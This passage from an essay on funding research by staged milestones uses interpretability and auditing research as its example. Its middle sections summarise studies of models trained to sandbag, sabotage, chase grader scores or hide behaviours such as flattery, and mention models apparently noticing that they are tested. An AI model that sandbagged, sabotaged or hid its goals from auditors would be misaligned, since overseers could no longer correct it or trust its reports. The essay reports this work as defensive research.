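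**Projects should log every change of plan and the reason for it.** The entry, for which a page is usually enough, should give the date, the evidence, who made the decision and whether the new goal is easier. The project's leaders should also estimate their chance of reaching the old goal if they carried on. A leader who writes "70%, but it no longer matters" is arguing that the old goal has lost its value, while one who writes "5%" is arguing that it is probably out of reach, and a funder can check these claims in different ways. Results the team already has when the plan changes shouldn't count towards the new goal.

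**Some reviewers should stay throughout.** Frégnac is right that reviewers need to remember what a project used to promise. But people who have approved a project's changes for ten years may not want to find that they were wrong. On a panel of five, two members could stay for the whole project to explain its history, and three could join for the final evaluation and decide the scores. The panel should interview critics and people who left, as well as the project's leaders.

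A funder can score the original and new goals separately. The funder marks each original goal as met, missed, abandoned before a fair test, or still open. The new goals get their own scores, and the funder never averages the two sets, because a long list of easy new goals would then hide one important failure.

The separate scores also protect a project that misses its first goal but still makes something worth paying for, which evaluators could overlook if they looked only at the original promises. Frégnac recalls the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 review of artificial intelligence for a British research council, which found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Lighthill was largely right about the promises, but the cuts that followed damaged British research in a field that later succeeded.

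This procedure would not catch every weakened goal. Leaders can write plausible reasons for bad changes, and some will promise less at the start so they have less to explain later. Requiring a page for every adjustment to an experiment would also be a nuisance, so the log should cover only the numbered claims. Funders need separate rules for deciding when to stop a project.

Here is how it might work for one claim from each programme.

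| | Human Brain Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | "Ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" | Show in one narrow field that a safeguarded AI system beats existing operations on performance and robustness |
| What changed | Infrastructure became the main commitment before the first grant; the emulation later faded from the objectives | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning team and the next round of physical applications |
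| Reason | Mediators called whole-brain simulation premature in 2015; the project's scientists later called a full replica unachievable | Fast AI progress, open access to dangerous models and less hope of international agreement |
| Quality of the reason | Good, but critics had given it years earlier | Good for the first part; thinly supported for the rest |
| Score for the old goal | Missed | Still open, but without its main source of money |
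| New goal | A lasting platform for brain research | Practical, AI-assisted verification of important software |
| Score for the new goal | Met so far; the current grant ends in 2026 | Too early to score; needs a pass mark |

The Human Brain Project's original claim is better labelled "missed" than "still open", because the project has ended and nobody is continuing the emulation under its name. The project's supporters could object that the claim had no deadline, so "still open" is literally correct, but that label would reward the project for not setting a date.

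ARIA still has a year to meet its original claim. The smaller physical projects are continuing, and one team has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of the industry's supply chains. If any team beats an existing system and provides a proper guarantee, ARIA will have met the claim despite cancelling most of the plan for it. If none does, the final report should say that ARIA abandoned the gatekeeper before giving it a fair test, even if the cybersecurity projects turn out well.

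## How should a safety agenda set milestones and release money?

A record of changed goals helps people judge a project at the end, but a funder also has to decide along the way whether to keep paying. To do that, the funder needs milestones set in advance. Each milestone specifies a result and a date, and an outsider can judge whether it was met. The funder can then use staged funding, releasing the money in parts that each depend on the result of a test.

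### Four kinds of milestone

Suppose an interpretability team wants money to build tools that find hidden problems in AI models. Its milestones could measure four different things.

**Outputs** are things the team produces, such as four papers and a free software tool by the end of the second year. They are easy to check, and a team that has done nothing won't have any. But the team controls them almost completely and can split one result into four papers. The Human Brain Project's 3,000 publications and reports didn't show how close it was to emulating a brain.

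**Adoption** means that other people use the work. It is harder to fake, because users have to spend their own time on the work. But people also adopt tools because they are free, fashionable or made by their employer. Many researchers took up sparse autoencoders before DeepMind's team found that a much simpler probe was better at detecting harmful requests.

**Capability on a blind test** means finding something that another group has hidden. This is much more informative, but the score depends on how well the other group hid it, and a team may become good at the test and nothing else.

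**Results that would change a decision** come closest to what a safety funder wants. For example, a company might agree beforehand to delay a model's release if the tool finds signs of sabotage. But the company makes that decision, not the researchers. It may ignore a correct warning because it is in a hurry, or act on a false alarm because it is nervous. Even an excellent tool won't change any decisions if the company's models are fine.

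A funder can use outputs to check that work is under way, but it should release large sums only for results on blind tests and for research that changes decisions. The funder also needs a test for each major promise. MICrONS, for example, could count synapses but had no test for whether anyone had found an algorithm.

### The value of a cheap test

Suppose a project costs 100, has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 800 if it succeeded. A funder that pays for all of it at once can expect to lose 20:

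0.1 × 800 − 100 = −20.

Now suppose the funder spends the first 10 on a test. Of the projects that would succeed, 90% pass, and of those that would fail, 20% pass. The chance of a pass is

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.27.

The funder pays the remaining 90 only after a pass, so its expected gain is

(0.09 × 800) − 10 − (0.27 × 90) = 37.7.

The funder now avoids most of the cost of failure, though the project is no better than before. A pass raises the chance of success from 10% to 33%, and a fail lowers it to about 1%.

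If every project passes, the funder always spends the full 100 and is back to losing 20. The result is the same if the test is good but the funder never stops a project. Frégnac describes the pressure to continue in massively funded projects, which, once launched, "must go on, as planned".

Testing also takes time, which matters if AI safety work has to be ready before a dangerous system arrives. The last column of this table assumes that the test delays the project by a year and that that deadline has a 1% chance of arriving each month, as in the earlier example.

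| Chance of success | Expected gain, all paid at once | Expected gain, test first | Test first, with a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | 37.7 | 29.5 |
| 30% | 140 | 169.1 | 144.6 |
| 50% | 300 | 300.5 | 259.6 |

The test is worth running on the long shot even if it takes a year, but it is almost worthless for the project with an even chance, even without a delay. That project would still have an 11% chance of success after failing the test, so spending the remaining 90 would return an expected 89. Stopping it would barely benefit the funder, and a test is worth paying for only if its result could change what the funder does. Funders should therefore test long shots first and fund the strongest proposals without a test. They can avoid most of the delay by paying the team to keep working while the judges deliberate.

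A team may also learn to pass the test without improving its research. If coaching raises the share of doomed projects that pass from 20% to 60%, the expected gain on the long shot falls from 37.7 to 5.3, and it reaches zero at about 67%. The best protection is for an outsider to write new test cases each time and keep them secret.

### Auditing games

Interpretability researchers already have tests of this kind, called auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden problem, and another group tries to identify it. In the 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated graders used in its training, and three of four teams discovered it.

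People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These scores may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same game while developing them.

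Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a new interpretability tool and a game used to test it. One copy of a model translates another copy's internal activity into words, and a third copy tries to reconstruct the activity from those words. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description has probably kept the important information. The model in the game had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an auditor had to find the single motive behind them without seeing the training data. Auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

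The tool made auditors at least four times as likely to succeed, but those who had it still failed about six times out of seven. The team would have passed a milestone of tripling the success rate and failed a milestone of finding the motive most of the time. A funder has to choose between such milestones before anyone knows the results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used rules that a funder could copy. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and gave the others harmless quirks to cause false alarms. To win, a blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any of the others was. It also had to present clear evidence, which a referee judged.

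The blue team had 160 person-hours for its first attempt and judged one of the five models correctly. It then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and judged two correctly. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. One blue team and five models are too few to establish a detection rate, but the team showed a serious weakness when it accused all three innocent models on its first attempt. It could not have made that mistake in a game with only guilty models.

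Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, set an easier problem. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't train them to hide it, and they added two harmless models. One of the paper's authors, who didn't know which models were which, worked with an automated auditor and identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries lost the clearest evidence among thousands of conversations.

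*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many varied texts for the model to continue. Tools that looked inside the model did worse than that overall, but some helped with particular behaviours. One model was secretly hostile to AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without one.

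### What passing does not prove

A team's score may depend on how the test models were trained. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real problems arise. The models were tiny by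 current standards, but anyone who uses planted problems as a milestone should take this result seriously.

A tool can also do well in its developers' tests but help much less in a full investigation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that its tool, which answers questions about a model's internal activity, uncovered a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability tool. In AuditBench, it helped with some behaviours but trailed the best methods that didn't look inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes ignored a useful tool, followed its false leads or failed to understand its evidence.

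*Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how well success on planted problems carries over to natural ones. Models may also notice that they are being tested. An Anthropic tool suggested that Claude suspected this on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The tool's output sometimes includes invented details, so these figures are uncertain.

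Auditors can make their tests more realistic by using materials from real use, such as codebases. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave such materials to an automated auditor in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, the rate at which its conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, though most still did not pass.

Small samples are also a problem. A tool that finds all 30 problems in a test could still miss almost one in ten similar problems, because a tool with that miss rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

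### How funders release money now

The US defence research agency DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions devised by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. The first question in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* is what the programme is trying to do, answered without jargon, and the last is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. The Human Brain Project's organisers could have answered the questions about cost and time, but they would have struggled to describe an exam that would show whether they had emulated a brain's abilities.

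DARPA's programme managers are scientists and engineers who join the agency for three to five years and are given a lot of power. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), they design a programme, choose the research teams and track the teams' progress against technical milestones. DARPA pursues long-term work through a series of short programmes. According to *The DARPA Model*, the agency can follow up promising results and end or redirect the rest.

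This approach may drive some researchers away. Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. During the same period, the share of the agency's money going to university researchers halved. Tether also moved DARPA towards military applications, so the milestones may not have caused the drop. But a professor with doctoral students to support has good reason to avoid a sponsor that might stop paying halfway through.

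It is hard to show that the DARPA model produces better research, because one success on the scale of the internet can justify many failures. Some of the best data come from ARPA-E, a similar agency for energy research. Its managers can quickly end a project that isn't progressing, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied the agency's internal records and found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects they had cut produced fewer early results than other projects of the same final size. This suggests managers usually cut the weaker projects, though the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work.

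Other governments and departments have copied DARPA. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), the first leader of the US health agency ARPA-H recalls worrying that the agency would become "a cargo cult with all the ARPA window dressing". A funder that sets go/no-go milestones but never stops a project would fit that description.

A focused research organisation is a non-profit start-up with a full-time team, one technical goal and about five years to work. The American non-profit Convergent Research has helped to launch several since 2021, including E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper ways to map brains. The format suits tools that are too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. A fixed end date also reduces the temptation to keep an institution going for its own sake. But if the only real test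 comes in the fifth year, the funder has little evidence to act on before then. Few of these organisations have finished, so it is too early to say how well they work.

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, like the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. Advisers who help write full applications don't sit on the panel that assesses them, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. But the fund's own team decides at the end whether each project met its agreed goals. Monthly reports protect the institute from paying a team that has stopped working, but they can't show whether the team's idea is sound. That is a reasonable compromise for grants that average roughly £450,000.

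Meeting every milestone doesn't guarantee more money, either. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round was due to open in summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Large foundations rely more on their own judgement. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million over five years for a new AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The foundation recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers. Recording the forecast was good practice. Growth was a fair measure because the grant was meant to help build a field, but a centre could meet both conditions without discovering anything.

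When the same foundation increased its support for MIRI in 2017, it relied heavily on one expert's praise for logical induction. An expert can recognise a valuable result that nobody thought to put in a milestone. But grantees can't know in advance what will earn a renewal, and outsiders can't tell what would have ended the funding.

### A three-stage plan

A funder could release the money for a hypothetical $20 million interpretability agenda in stages. The team claims that its tools will find serious problems that other methods miss. To test this claim, a comparison team gets the same time and the same AI investigators, and may use any method that doesn't look inside the model.

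| | Planted problems | Real faults | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to September 2027 | October 2027 to June 2028 | July 2028 to June 2029 |
| Money | $2 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Test | 100 models, 60 with a hidden problem | 20 faults that AI companies have explained but not published | 40 models added to companies' pre-release checks, 20 of them faulty |
| Pass mark | Find at least 9 more problems than the comparison team, and accuse no more than 4 sound models | Explain at least 12 faults, including 5 that the comparison team can't | Staff hold back at least 16 faulty models, 4 more than staff without the tool, and no more than 2 sound ones |

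In the planted-problems stage, the judge should use at least six training methods, so the result doesn't depend on one that makes problems easy to find. Suppose only one team finds the problem in 20 of the models. To finish at least 9 ahead, the interpretability team must be the one that finds it in at least 15 of them. It would do that about 2% of the time with a useless tool, which gives it an even chance on each model, and about 93% of the time with a tool that gives it an 85% chance on each. Judging by AuditBench's results, today's tools for looking inside models would probably fail, so a pass would show real progress, and a failure would end the agenda after a tenth of its budget had been spent.

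**Real faults.** Companies find faults that they can later explain. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers traced this to particular training data. The judge would check the team's explanation against the company's. Twenty faults is a small sample, but success on them would be better evidence about ordinary models than success on another hundred planted problems. The plan doesn't specify a model, so the judge can use recent ones.

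Staff would know that the judge was adding test models to their normal work, but not which models were the tests. This would show whether the tool improves release decisions, and nobody would have to wait for a dangerous model to appear.

The judge should be a university or government laboratory that receives no other money from the funder. It would train or collect the test models, keep the answers secret and publish the scores within a month. The funder would pay the whole fee in advance, from a separate budget, so that the judge's pay would not depend on the result.

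Under the stopping rule, missing a pass mark would end the agenda. The team would get six months' pay to publish its methods and failures and look for other work. It could repeat a test only if the judge found a mistake in the test, and nobody could lower a pass mark after seeing a score. If the judge was late, the funder would keep paying the team at the same rate. The funder could also end the agenda early if AI companies were about to build the same tools, which was ARIA's reason for halting its machine-learning call.

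These pass marks are judgement calls, and another funder might reasonably choose stricter ones. Their exact level matters less than whether the funder publishes them before the team starts work.

### Do milestones punish theory?

Nine-month stages might suit a team that builds tools, but they would be a bad way to fund a theorist who doesn't yet know what the answer will look like. Frégnac describes a similar problem in the Human Brain Project, where managers monitored the productivity of individual researchers, engineers and even animal-care technicians more closely after the mediation. The project needed to keep key people for up to ten years, but its employment contracts were shorter on average than those in ordinary research grants. He thinks the resulting turnover made the science less effective and less ambitious.

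Another cause, besides milestones, was that some French institutions limited postdoctoral researchers to two years because they feared having to give them permanent jobs. A funder can avoid part of the problem by guaranteeing salaries well beyond the date of each test, and by testing the programme's main claims rather than counting each person's output.

But the objection is right about early theory, because there may be no cheap test that separates good ideas from bad ones. Suppose half of all projects pass the test in the earlier example, whether or not they would succeed. The funder then expects to lose 15, compared with 20 if it pays for everything at once and nothing if it never starts. The test also gives researchers a reason to choose safe problems.

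A better approach is to give small grants to many individual researchers. For the $20 million in the sample plan, a funder could support 20 theorists for five years at $200,000 a year each. The theorists would report honestly on their work each year, without promising a result by a certain date, and several outside experts would read the reports before deciding whether to renew the grants. The strong record of the Howard Hughes biologists supports this kind of patience. It can produce results like MIRI's logical induction, which nobody in 2014 could sensibly have promised by 2016.

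This freedom should depend on the size of the request and the claim behind it. Markram wanted supercomputers, more than a hundred partner institutions and a billion euros, and he had given the public a date. If AI safety theorists ask for money on that scale, or say their theory will make AI systems safe within four years, the funder should ask them for a test and a stopping rule too.
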